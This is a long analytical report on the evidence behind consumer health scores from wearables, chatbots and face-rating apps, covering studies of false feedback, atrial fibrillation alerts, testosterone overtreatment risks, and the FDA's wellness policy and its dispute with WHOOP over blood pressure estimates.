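A mismatch can occur even when the sensor works, because talking, swallowing and drinking water affect heart rhythm even on a calm day. Companies can argue that their scores detect physical strain that people don't notice. That may be true, but they would have to show that the scores predict something else, such as illness or sick leave. For stress in the everyday sense, a person's own account is the closest thing to a reference standard.

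### A chatbot grades a heart

A chatbot asked to grade a decade of watch data produces a composite score with no fixed formula, so it can weight the signals differently each time.

ChatGPT Health gave Geoffrey Fowler's heart an F when he tested it. The grade rose to D after he connected his medical records, then ranged from F to B when he repeated the question several times, according to his column as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The column first appeared in The Washington Post on 26 January 2026, according to KFF Health News' *ChatGPT Health Appears To Just Be Winging It*.

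ChatGPT also failed to retain his age, his sex and some recent vital signs between conversations, and sometimes left his blood tests out of its analysis. Anthropic's Claude gave more consistent grades, from C to B−. It also treated the watch's VO2max estimate as accurate, grading that measurement D+.

Fowler's own doctor rejected the F and said his heart attack risk was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis "baseless" and the variation "totally unacceptable". He worried that the grades could frighten healthy people, and also that an unhealthy person might happen to get a B and be falsely reassured.

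OpenAI said it could not reproduce such wide swings, but acknowledged that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations. It was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies said their products were not meant to provide clinical assessments. The column does not name the model version behind either product, so nobody can repeat the test exactly or tell whether a later update fixed the problem.

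One user's test is enough to show inconsistency. ChatGPT gave the same heart both an F and a B on the same evidence, so at least one grade was wrong. A single case can also expose missing data or misleading wording, but it can't show how often ChatGPT misjudges people's hearts. Even if the user had been chosen at random, rather than being a columnist looking for flaws, one wrong answer would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

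Claude's grades were steadier, but Fowler's doctor did not give a letter grade to check them against. Some apparent failures are also open to dispute. Fowler noted that neither chatbot suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that his doctor chose to check. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* raises the possibility that a man at such low risk did not need the test, and that the doctor may have ordered it to reassure him.

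Fowler did find the chatbot useful for plotting his data and for narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. A user can check those answers against the recorded steps, whereas grading "heart health" requires judging which measurements matter and how much to trust them.

### The developers' own tests

Topol argued that a chatbot needs an underlying specialised model that has learned how body data relate to health outcomes. Google has built something close to this, called SensorFM, which Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*. The model was trained on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people. It turns watch data into predictions, such as whether the wearer has high blood pressure, and passes them to a chatbot.

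To test the combination, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write three health summaries for each of 31 real people. The first used only demographic details and daily watch data. The second added SensorFM's predictions, and the third replaced those predictions with the person's actual health information. Four clinicians, who did not know which version they were reading, rated each summary on five criteria, including relevance and potential harm, for a total of 1,860 ratings.

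The summaries with predictions scored significantly better than those without on all five criteria, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of summaries based on actual health information. Narayanswamy and colleagues conclude that the predictions were about as useful to the chatbot as the real information. This slightly overstates the result, because a summary can be relevant and personal even if it rests on a wrong prediction, and a non-significant difference does not prove that two versions are equally good.

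The 1,860 ratings also come from only 31 people. Even if none of their summaries had contained a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still have been as high as 9%. The test didn't allow follow-up questions, and it compared different inputs rather than repeated answers to the same input, so it doesn't show whether a specialised model would have prevented the swings Fowler saw. Testing this would mean asking the chatbot the same question many times for each person, as Wang, Lane and Waki did with meal photos, and comparing the answers with a doctor's assessment.

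SensorFM's predictions beat those of a model using only demographic details on 24 of 30 tasks, so the watch data did add information. But for several conditions, including insulin resistance, demographic details alone were already quite predictive.

### Health Guardian on sale

In September 2026, Google began selling features based on this research under the name Health Guardian. Google's announcement, *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026), presents monthly blood pressure and insulin resistance trends as a way to catch changes early, though its footnotes are much more cautious.

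| Feature | Main text | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin Resistance Trends | Catch changes early; many people are unaware of them | Not a prescreener for diabetes |
| Blood Pressure Trends | Spot persistently higher trends; six in ten people don't notice a rise | Not a prescreener for hypertension |

The two columns are hard to reconcile. If the purpose is to alert people who don't know that their blood pressure has risen, most buyers would call that screening. News coverage can widen the gap. Mehta (2026) announced the launch under the headline *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, which describes a use that Google's footnotes rule out. In Japan and Mexico, Google calls the same features "vascular stress" and "metabolic stress" trends.

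Blood Pressure Trends uses a model called WavesFM. *WavesFM* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 58 yes-or-no questions about people's characteristics, habits, illnesses and medicines, using data from 11,736 people. The model's average area under the curve was 0.767, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A version that used summary measures such as heart rate and movement, without the detailed pulse wave, reached 0.729.

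Participants reported their own answers, which is a serious limitation because a person with undiagnosed hypertension would have answered "no", and the evaluation would count the model as wrong for flagging them. The model may also partly detect treatment, since it identified users of calcium channel blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug, with an area under the curve of 0.80. Google's announcement cites a Fitbit hypertension study as validation but gives no error rates. The 11,736 people in the WavesFM evaluation also came from a Fitbit hypertension study, so the announcement may be citing the same evidence.

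The evidence for insulin resistance is more specific. *Can a Watch Detect Insulin Resistance?* (Budhraja, 2026), a post on the blog of the health-data company Sahha, describes a Google Research study of 1,165 people across the United States who shared watch data and had blood tests. Using only watch data and demographic details, the model detected insulin resistance with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. Adding a panel of blood tests raised these to 76% and 84%, and sensitivity reached 93% in obese, sedentary people. However, the watch feature does not use blood tests.

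At the lower figures, if 150 of 1,000 wearers had insulin resistance, the model would flag 90 of them and miss 60. It would also flag 170 people without the condition. The feature on sale uses a newer model, SensorFM, and may be more accurate, but as of late August Google had published no error rates for it.

Google's announcement also says every feature was tested against "gold-standard" devices and protocols. For insulin resistance, the gold standard is a clamp test, in which researchers infuse insulin and glucose and measure how the body responds. The study instead used an index calculated from fasting glucose and insulin. This was a sensible choice for a study of more than a thousand people, but the index can vary by about 23.5% between two measurements of the same person.

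A monthly trend raises a further problem because it depends on measuring changes within one person. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that modelling differences between people is not the same as forecasting an individual's health, and they call for research on changes within a person. The British fitness model, for example, estimated fitness much better than changes in fitness.

Buyers may also struggle to find out which features they will get, a problem that accuracy studies would not reveal. In *Google's newest health features are a confusing mess*, an October article for the technology site Android Authority, Boxall (2026) found that Google's August overview included the Fitbit Air wristband, but its later launch post and help page mentioned only the Pixel Watch. Fitbit owners then discovered that the sleep-breathing feature was missing from their app. They also need a $10 monthly subscription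 for features that Pixel Watch 5 owners get free. Another feature, which calls for help if blood oxygen falls dangerously low, was available in 14 countries but not in the United States, and required a Pixel phone.

In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) explained in November why liking the features did not mean trusting them. Boxall had worn several devices for months, including the Fitbit Air and Pixel Watch 5, and showed their data to doctors, nurses and paramedics at a series of appointments. They all dismissed the readings as unreliable and ran their own tests, which found nothing wrong.

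This was one person's experience, and the clinicians were judging readings such as breathing rate, heart rate variability and blood oxygen, not Google's new trend reports. They may also have been too dismissive of some measurements. But Google tells users to take concerning trends to a professional, who has little basis for deciding what to do about them without seeing error rates. Boxall had booked an appointment because of the data, and later wondered whether constant monitoring had drawn attention to changes that didn't matter.

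## Studies of users: reassurance, worry and changed behaviour

One columnist's unnecessary appointments can't show how health readings usually affect people. Researchers have tested this more directly by randomly assigning volunteers invented readings, so any difference between the groups comes from the reading and not from their bodies.

### False scores for sleep and readiness

In the best-known experiment, Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning*, wired students to equipment that supposedly showed how they had slept. They told some students that REM sleep had made up an above-average 28.7% of their night, and others that it had made up only 16.2%. Among the first 50 students, those given the good news scored 34.81 on a hard arithmetic test, compared with 22.13 for the rest. Jarrett (2014), in *"Placebo sleep" can boost your mental performance*, points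 out that adults normally score about 36, so the bad news seems to have lowered scores more than the good news raised them. A second experiment, run by someone who did not know what each student had been told, again found a difference in arithmetic scores.

Later studies have mostly found effects on how people feel, not on how they perform. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that showed a false sleep result when they got up. By evening, those with a bad result felt sleepier and less alert than those with a good one, but the groups did not differ significantly on a vigilance test. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the difference in how people felt may have come from good results making them feel better.

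In *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables "Unproductive"?* (Carnes, 2026), 19 recreational runners completed three 5-kilometre time trials. Before two of them, the runners received feedback from a fake device that they were well recovered or poorly recovered. Their finishing times were similar. After good feedback, they felt readier to run (76 against 67 on a 100-point scale) and later rated their run more highly (86 against 74).

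These results make composite scores harder to validate. If a readiness score changes how ready people feel, asking them how they feel after they have seen it will make the score look more accurate than it is. WHOOP compared its age score with members' ratings of their own health, and those members see the company's other scores every day.

A single bad sleep score may have little effect. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed people a score of either 92 or 22 out of 100, supposedly calculated from their sleep diaries. Among the 46 people with complete data, the low score had no detectable effect on racing thoughts at bedtime or on sleep over the following week. The participants were meant to be good sleepers, but they averaged 9.3 on a questionnaire where scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep. This pilot study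 also did not test the effect of receiving a score every morning, as people with wearables do.

### Forty percent fewer steps

The longest of these experiments lasted five weeks. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, gave 162 adults an Apple Watch that showed no step count for the first week. After that, one group saw accurate counts, another saw counts 40% too low and a third saw counts 40% too high. A fourth group saw accurate counts and watched short videos encouraging them to value everyday activity as exercise.

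People who saw low counts walked as much as before, but they thought their activity was less adequate. Compared with the group that saw accurate counts, their mental health and self-esteem got worse, and they reported eating more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables. The difference in mental health was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Their blood pressure and heart rate also rose, which would be the most striking result if it held up. The changes in all four groups make it doubtful:

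| Steps shown | Change in mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Change in resting heart rate (beats a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| 40% too low | +1.7 | +3.9 |
| 40% too high | +1.0 | +3.6 |
| Accurate, plus videos | +1.3 | +0.9 |

Discouragement can't explain why heart rate rose almost as much in people shown inflated step counts. Blood pressure rose in every group except the comparison group, so a chance fall in that group may account for much of the difference.

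The psychological results are a little more convincing. Zahrt and colleagues compared the low-count and accurate-count groups on 18 measures and found significant differences on seven, where chance would typically produce about one. But many of the measures overlap, each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory.

### Do trackers make people more active?

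Accurate counts did not make people walk more in that experiment either. Trials that compare people with and without trackers are more encouraging. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, a 2026 meta-analysis of older adults with health conditions, combined 37 trials with 3,670 participants. Those with trackers took 1,671 more steps a day in the short term, or 1,497 more (roughly 15 minutes of walking) in the better-run trials. *Benefits of wearable-based cardiac rehabilitation interventions* reports a gain of 1,060 steps for people with coronary artery disease.

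The gain may not last. Only three trials in the 2026 meta-analysis followed people for longer, and their combined result was compatible with anything from 963 fewer steps a day to 3,058 more. *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function*, a 2025 meta-analysis of older adults, found that the gain shrank from 0.58 standard deviations at the end of the programme to 0.23 at a later follow-up. Only 4 of the 15 trials reported that follow-up, so some of the drop could be due to differences between those trials and the rest.

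Zahrt and colleagues may have found no gain because their volunteers already walked about 7,000 steps a day, well above the American average, and nobody set them goals. Many trials add goals or coaching, so it is hard to attribute any gain to the tracker alone. The coronary trials don't fit neatly with the idea that these additions explain the gain, because steps rose by 1,850 in trials without additional components and by 570 in trials with them.

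The evidence is thinner for sleep. *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables* (2025) describes Oura Ring users whose measured sleep did not improve over a year, although they said the ring had helped their sleep and habits. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* reports better results from a more targeted approach. The researchers sent workers accurate feedback on randomly chosen days, and those with unstable sleep slept longer after receiving it.

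Most of this evidence concerns step counts and hours of sleep, which a user can understand and act on. It doesn't show that adding a readiness score or a biological age would help.

### When an alert finds something

A heart-rhythm alert can lead to a diagnosis that a person would not otherwise have received. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 0.52% of the 419,297 people in the Apple Heart Study received an irregular-pulse notification. The researchers posted ECG patches to people who had been notified, and 34% of the 450 who returned a usable one had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. The rest may still have had atrial fibrillation when they were notified, because it can come and go. The 450 were only about a fifth of the people notified, and they may not have been typical.

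The EQUAL trial in the Netherlands provides stronger evidence because it had a control group. Researchers randomly assigned 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* reports new atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the control group, about one extra diagnosis for every 14 people who had a watch. More than half of the episodes in the watch group caused no symptoms, according to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*.

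No one has shown that diagnosing atrial fibrillation with a watch leads to fewer strokes. Doctors treat the condition with drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding, so whether treatment does more good than harm depends on how dangerous the newly found episodes are. In GUARD-AF, a trial of ECG patches in nearly 12,000 people aged 70 or over, screening raised diagnoses from 3.3% to 5%. Stroke led to hospital admission for 0.7% of people in the screening group and 0.6% in the other group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025). The pandemic ended the trial early and strokes were rare, so it could have missed a modest benefit. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a 2026 review, found no published trial of whether smartwatch alerts prevent strokes. Heartline, a study designed to answer that question,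 had not yet reported.

### Worry, repeated checks and extra visits

Rosman and colleagues (2024, *Journal of the American Heart Association*) surveyed 172 people with atrial fibrillation, about half of whom used a wearable. Users were more preoccupied with their symptoms than non-users and used more health care for their condition. About one in five users felt intense fear and anxiety in response to irregular-rhythm notifications. Anxious patients may be more likely to buy a wearable, so the survey can't show how much of the difference the wearable caused.

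*When smartwatches contribute to health anxiety in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Rosman and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case of repeated checking. A 70-year-old woman recorded 916 ECGs in a year and visited clinics and emergency departments 12 times. Most of the recordings showed a normal rhythm.

Wyatt and colleagues (2020) reviewed the records of 264 Mayo Clinic patients who had reported an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch. About 11% received a heart diagnosis that required action. The other visits took time and money, though some of those patients had symptoms that needed checking anyway. The study did not measure whether a normal result ended the patients' worry.

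In 2017, Baron and colleagues used the name "orthosomnia" for a perfectionist pursuit of ideal sleep data, based on three patients. Stanford Lifestyle Medicine's *Sleep Anxiety in the Age of Data* describes a plausible loop in which a poor score causes worry, the worry disturbs sleep and the next score is worse. Gavriloff and colleagues tested only the first part of this loop and showed that a false score affects how people feel the next day. Robson and colleagues looked for an effect on the following nights and found none.

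The opposite risk is that a watch that gives no alert reassures someone who is ill. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports on a trial of two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke. How well the watches detected atrial fibrillation depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long patients wore the device. Apple's hypertension feature also misses more than half of cases. These studies show that missed cases are common, and it is reasonable to worry that people who receive no alert will put off a check-up, but none of the studies measured whether they do.

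### Face scores and teenage boys

Some apps score a face for attractiveness, often as part of "looksmaxxing", an online trend of trying to maximise one's looks. They assess much the same features as TestMaxxer does from a selfie. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *'Looksmaxxing' Trend Poses Risks for Boys and Teens* (2026) lists these features as jawline, cheekbones, masculinity and skin quality. The developer of Umax, one of the best-known apps, told Fortune (2024) that it had more than 7 million downloads and that 90% of its users were males aged 16 to 45. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) reports that some newer services compare two users' faces live and declare a winner while viewers mock the loser.

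A low score can also lead to a sale. An article republished by the Australian Psychological Society reports that there are at least 26 face-rating apps, and that brands pay some of them when a user clicks on a product that is supposed to fix a flaw. The App Store listing for *PSL* offers a rating and a custom routine, and promises to make users "Top-Tier Attractive in 90 days". Attractiveness has no reference standard, so users can't prove a score wrong, and an app can easily show them an improvement after a purchase.

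In an August 2026 essay for MedPage Today, Davis Austria described a clinician's own test of such apps. Such a test can show what an app tells a user, but not how often boys are harmed. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins report a large rise in eating disorders and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) among teenagers. The apps may contribute, but boys who use them also see the influencers, restrictive diets and steroid advice that surround the trend. Boys who already dislike their looks may also be the most likely to download one. The Korea Times notes that research is still needed on how competitive scoring affects teenagers.

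### From a low score to a prescription

Testosterone therapy is a more expensive remedy than skin cream. Stone (2026) reports in *Who really needs testosterone?* that social media is full of claims about the therapy and that the US military plans to screen service members for low testosterone. Bhasin and colleagues' 2018 guideline recommends against routine screening of men in the general population.

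*Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel and colleagues, 2025) analysed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests, including one for testosterone. About 87% of the posts mentioned benefits and 15% mentioned harms. About two-thirds came from accounts with a financial interest in the test. The study did not measure how many viewers went on to buy a test or start treatment.

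Suppose a healthy man of 25 gets a low score from an app and orders a blood test. If his level is normal, the test should reassure him. But if he takes it in the afternoon or after a bad night, he might get one low result and start treatment without the two low morning results that guidelines require. Most men in the University of Michigan study started treatment without those two results.

Treatment could then make him temporarily infertile. Testosterone from a gel or injection causes the brain to release less LH and FSH, the two hormones that stimulate the testes. The testes then make less testosterone and far fewer sperm, sometimes none. The effect is reliable enough that researchers have tested testosterone as a male contraceptive. Liu and colleagues (2006) combined data on 1,549 men from such trials and estimated that sperm counts returned to a normal threshold in 67% of men within 6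 months of stopping and in 90% within 12 months. Recovery may take longer after years of use or high doses. Bhasin and colleagues advise against starting treatment in men who plan to have children soon.

Stopping testosterone can also be unpleasant, because the man's own production takes time to restart. He may feel tired and have a truly low blood level for a while, which could convince him that the app had been right.

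The evidence on other harms comes mostly from older men who did have low testosterone. In a trial of 5,204 men aged 45 to 80, published by Lincoff and colleagues in 2023, testosterone treatment did not increase heart attacks or strokes, but 3.5% of treated men developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 2.4% on placebo. The trial doesn't establish the risk for a healthy man of 25, who also has less to gain from treatment.

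Researchers have measured some of the steps from a wrong score to infertility, but not the ones that involve the apps:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An app gives a healthy man a low score | Likely with so weak a signal, but nobody has measured how often |
| The score makes him feel worse | Measured for false sleep and step readings, assumed for testosterone |
| He orders a test or contacts a clinic | Assumed |
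| A doctor prescribes without two low morning tests | Measured in one US health system, not in app users |
| Treatment suppresses his sperm production | Measured in contraceptive trials |

The missing evidence on the third step would be the easiest to collect, because a company that sells both the score and the remedy can already see whether users with low scores buy more.

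## United States medical-device law and the WHOOP dispute

Under US medical-device law, what a company has to show depends mainly on what it intends people to use its product for. US law does not require every company that sells a health score to show that the score works.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. To determine what a product is intended for, FDA regulations let the agency consider the company's claims, the product's design and how the company sells it, so the agency does not have to accept the company's own account of its intentions.

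The same kind of sensor can therefore need clearance when sold for one use but not for another. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) gives the example of pulse oximeters. The FDA has separate categories for oximeters sold for sport, aviation or wellness, whereas those for hospital use need clearance. To get clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Device makers may also have to register with the FDA, follow its labelling and manufacturing rules, and report injuries and malfunctions.

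### Not a device, or a device that the FDA leaves alone

In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. To be excluded, software must be intended by the company "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and be "unrelated to" the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. The exclusion covers a step counter that encourages people to walk, but not an app that prescribes walks to treat diabetes.

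The FDA also has a general wellness policy for both physical products and software. It published a draft in 2015 and a final version in 2016, then revised it in 2019 and January 2026. To qualify, a product must be low risk and have only a wellness purpose. Its maker can claim that it helps with things like fitness, sleep, stress or sexual function, without mentioning a disease. The maker can also say that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic disease, or may help people live well with one, if the link between the habits and the disease is well accepted.

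For products that qualify, the FDA does not intend to examine whether they are devices, or to enforce the device rules if they are. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out how the exclusion and the policy fit together:

| Purpose of a low-risk product | Software | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging general health, unrelated to disease | Not a device | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
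| Encouraging habits that may reduce the risk or impact of a chronic disease | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |

These products would seem the same to a buyer, but the law treats them differently. Congress would have to change the law to make excluded software a device again, whereas the FDA can change its enforcement policy by itself because guidance binds neither the agency nor the public.

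According to the guidance, products that are legally devices are generally outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over consumer products, although the commission may have powers under other laws. If the FDA has also chosen not to enforce its rules, a faulty wellness device could get little attention from either agency.

### WHOOP and the FDA

WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights in May 2025. Each day the app showed an estimated range and midpoint for the user's blood pressure on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange. The company's website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade health & performance insights".

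FDA staff discussed the feature with WHOOP on 15 and 27 May. In a letter of 2 June, the company argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis or treatment and that the 2016 exclusion applied. The FDA rejected both arguments on 14 July in its *WARNING LETTER WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

The FDA's main argument was that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It reasoned that a product designed to give such estimates was therefore intended for diagnosis, even if its maker never mentioned a disease. The FDA had already cleared blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention hypertension, and it saw no relevant difference between their readings and WHOOP's daily range.

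The agency also argued that disclaimers could not outweigh the feature's design. It cited evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, even though WHOOP said it was not a medical device.

Third, the FDA argued that a wrong blood pressure reading is not low risk. A man with hypertension might see a falsely low estimate and conclude he was well. His doctor might then dismiss a high reading at the clinic as "white coat hypertension", a rise caused by nerves, and leave him untreated. The agency added that it already regulated blood pressure monitors. Its wellness policy treats the regulation of similar products as a sign that a product may not be low risk.

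The letter gave WHOOP 15 business days to respond and warned of possible seizure, a court injunction or fines.

WHOOP told its members that the feature was a wellness tool for understanding how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise. It compared the feature with tracking breathing rate or heart rate variability, which wearables commonly do without FDA review. It also said that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy, and that every user had to acknowledge that the feature was not a medical device.

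Replies from members gave some support to the FDA's argument about disclaimers. One member, who took medication for high blood pressure, had hoped to rely less on manual readings. Another had returned the wristband because it did not track blood pressure usefully. A few comments cannot show how common such expectations were. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticises the FDA for not detailing the scale or frequency of medical use.

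Another member reported entering made-up cuff readings and getting estimates within about 10 points of them each day, as would happen if the device mostly repeated its calibration. The comment is unverified. Publishing error figures from people whose blood pressure had changed since calibration would help show whether the device does this.

The claim that blood pressure is inherently diagnostic drew the strongest legal criticism. Gonzalez and colleagues pointed out that heart rate and blood oxygen also help doctors detect disease, yet the FDA had for years allowed wellness products to measure both. Karow argued that the same reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity.

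These examples are good evidence that the FDA's principle was too broad, but they are less useful for judging the risk of WHOOP's feature. A bathroom scale measures weight directly, and its owner can easily check it on another scale, whereas WHOOP infers blood pressure from signals that other changes in the body can also affect.

WHOOP's case had weaknesses. Karow notes that WHOOP sold the feature only in its highest membership tier, alongside FDA-cleared medical features, and that this encouraged customers to see them as similar. The model with the feature was called the WHOOP MG, short for "medical grade", according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

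The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025) reported that by mid-August WHOOP was refusing either to submit its blood pressure feature for review or to stop selling it. Marathon Handbook's *FDA Warns Whoop Over Blood Pressure Tool* quotes the company's chief executive, Will Ahmed, as saying that the feature was available in more than 50 countries without regulatory problems. In the same article, the hypertension specialist Ian Kronish was more cautious, saying that patients cannot make informed decisions without accurate readings.

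WHOOP also had political support. Weeks before the warning letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Karow said WHOOP appealed to Kennedy directly, but doubted that this would sway the FDA. The FDA later changed its policy, but the timing does not show that lobbying was the reason.

### A new policy and a closed case

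On 6 January 2026, the FDA published *General Wellness* (2026), which allows some products to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes. The law firm Covington called this a notable change of course and noted that the FDA had issued the revision as final guidance without a formal comment period.

Under the FDA's new policy, a blood pressure estimate no longer automatically made a product a medical device. The agency kept its objections to particular words and designs, including claims of "medical grade" accuracy and references to diagnostic thresholds. WHOOP could therefore keep the feature if it changed how it presented the results.

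The dispute ended in June with FDA's *CLOSEOUT LETTER WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The agency said it did "not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the feature "as modified". The decision excluded WHOOP's other products and any further changes.

The closeout letter mentions changes to the product and its labelling but does not list them. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that they included new boundaries on the dial, so that users would not think the app was classifying their blood pressure clinically. For example, a gauge that turned yellow at a systolic pressure of 130 would match the threshold for high blood pressure at home in American guidelines. Karow found in January that WHOOP had also removed claims of "medical" or "clinical" grade from its description of the feature. Neither account describes a change to the model that produces the estimates.

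In the closeout letter, the FDA said only that it would not enforce the rules. It did not clear the feature or accept WHOOP's argument that the feature was not a device, so the case did not settle whether blood pressure software can fall within the 2016 exclusion.

### What the guidance allows

A product that uses a sensor to estimate something about the body, such as blood pressure or glucose, can qualify for the wellness policy if it meets six conditions:

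1. It does not pierce the skin, and no part of it is an implant.
2. It does not use technology that could endanger people without specific controls.
3. Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
4. Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
5. It does not prompt or guide specific medical action.
6. It does not show values that mimic those used in medicine, unless testing has validated them.

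The maker must also intend the results solely for wellness. An app can show values, ranges and trends, and relate them to sleep, exercise or stress. It can also suggest seeing a health professional, within limits that FDA staff explained at a February industry event (Roberts and Deoras, 2026, *Refresh on General Wellness*).

| A wellness app may | It should not |
|---|---|
| Say that a visit to a health professional could help | Name a disease or recommend treatment |
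| Send a notification when resting heart rate passes 100 beats a minute | Show 100 as the clinical limit or mention tachycardia, the medical term for a fast heart rate |
| Say that a reading is high or low | Call it abnormal, or use colours or sounds that imply this |
| Notify users of values outside their usual range | Provide continuing alerts for managing a disease |

Roberts and Deoras approve, for example, the wording "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by advice to check with a doctor if this is unexpected. So an app can use a medical threshold to decide when to notify someone, but it can't tell the user what the threshold is. Withholding the threshold may stop people from treating the message as a diagnosis, but it also makes the message harder to evaluate.

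The rule on colours partly answers a question Karow raised in January about WHOOP's gauge. But Roberts and Deoras were discussing notifications, so it is less clear when a coloured dial on an ordinary results screen goes too far.

The guidance includes three new examples. Example 7, which closely resembles WHOOP's product, describes a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure to help users assess activity and recovery. The device qualifies if its blood pressure values are validated and none of its claims imply medical use.

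Example 8 is a glucose sensor for people who want to see how food affects them. Its purpose is acceptable because its maker warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it, but it does not qualify because its tiny needles pierce the skin. Example 9 is a non-invasive wearable for elite athletes that estimates electrolyte balance, lactate and haemoglobin. It qualifies if the values are validated and the maker restricts it to exercise and states that it is not for diagnosis.

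The FDA gave disclaimers little weight in the WHOOP letter, but they help the product in Example 9 qualify as general wellness. The other claims made for each product can explain the difference. A disclaimer can support a wellness purpose that is consistent with those claims, but it should not be enough to qualify a product that its maker also promotes as medical.

The guidance still recommends asking whether the FDA "actively regulates products of the same type". The agency used this test against WHOOP in 2025, and it still regulates blood pressure monitors. Roberts and Deoras say that these include non-invasive devices that are not solely for wellness. Whether a product is "of the same type" therefore seems to depend partly on its purpose, at least for blood pressure. A company that estimates a quantity missing from the guidance's examples cannot be sure that the FDA will read the phrase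 in the same way.

### What counts as validated

The sixth condition requires validation, but the guidance sets no error limit, sample size or reference method. A company can rely on its own testing. Roberts and Deoras confirm that there are "no specific requirements for validation". The FDA encourages companies to publish their results and consider relevant standards, and it may ask for a summary if they do not publish.

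Nobody has to check the evidence before the product goes on sale. Suppose a company calibrates a wristband with a cuff, tests it on 30 healthy people an hour later and finds an average error close to zero. It could call the values validated without testing whether the wristband detects a rise in blood pressure a month later. The FDA's draft guidance on testing would require much stronger evidence from companies seeking clearance, including readings after large changes in pressure.

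The FDA could reject the company's test if it asked for the summary and found it inadequate. But it would first need a reason to ask, and the policy gives it no routine way to learn about a poor test, because wellness products do not have to go through review.

Covington also points out that a company needs validation to show clinical values but cannot claim clinical accuracy or equivalence to a medical device, so it may struggle to explain its evidence to customers without breaking the rules. The company could perhaps avoid this by publishing how far a wristband's estimates differed from a cuff's readings, which would inform users without calling the wristband medical grade. The FDA has not said whether it would accept such wording in an advertisement.

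The guidance states that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it "has been shown to be safe and/or effective ...". A company would mislead its customers if it advertised a product's wellness status as FDA approval of the product's accuracy.

### Four outputs under the guidance

The answers below are an analysis of the guidance, not FDA rulings. They cover a testosterone score from 0 to 100, the same estimate in ng/dL, a progesterone curve from a wristband, and a biological age.

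A developer could probably present the testosterone score as encouragement to exercise, sleep and eat well. Fitness and sexual function are both acceptable wellness topics. A score of 62 does not resemble a laboratory result, so the validation condition probably would not apply. The app would have a problem if it said that a low score indicated hypogonadism (testosterone deficiency) or told the user to start testosterone treatment.

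**The same estimate in ng/dL.** Suppose the developer converts the score with this invented formula:

testosterone = 200 + 7 × score

An app that converts a score of 62 into a testosterone level of 634 ng/dL makes the result look like a blood test without adding any information about the user. If the estimate came from a selfie or another sensor, the developer would need to validate it. If the app also marked 300 ng/dL as the limit for low testosterone, it would be displaying a diagnostic threshold, which the policy does not allow.

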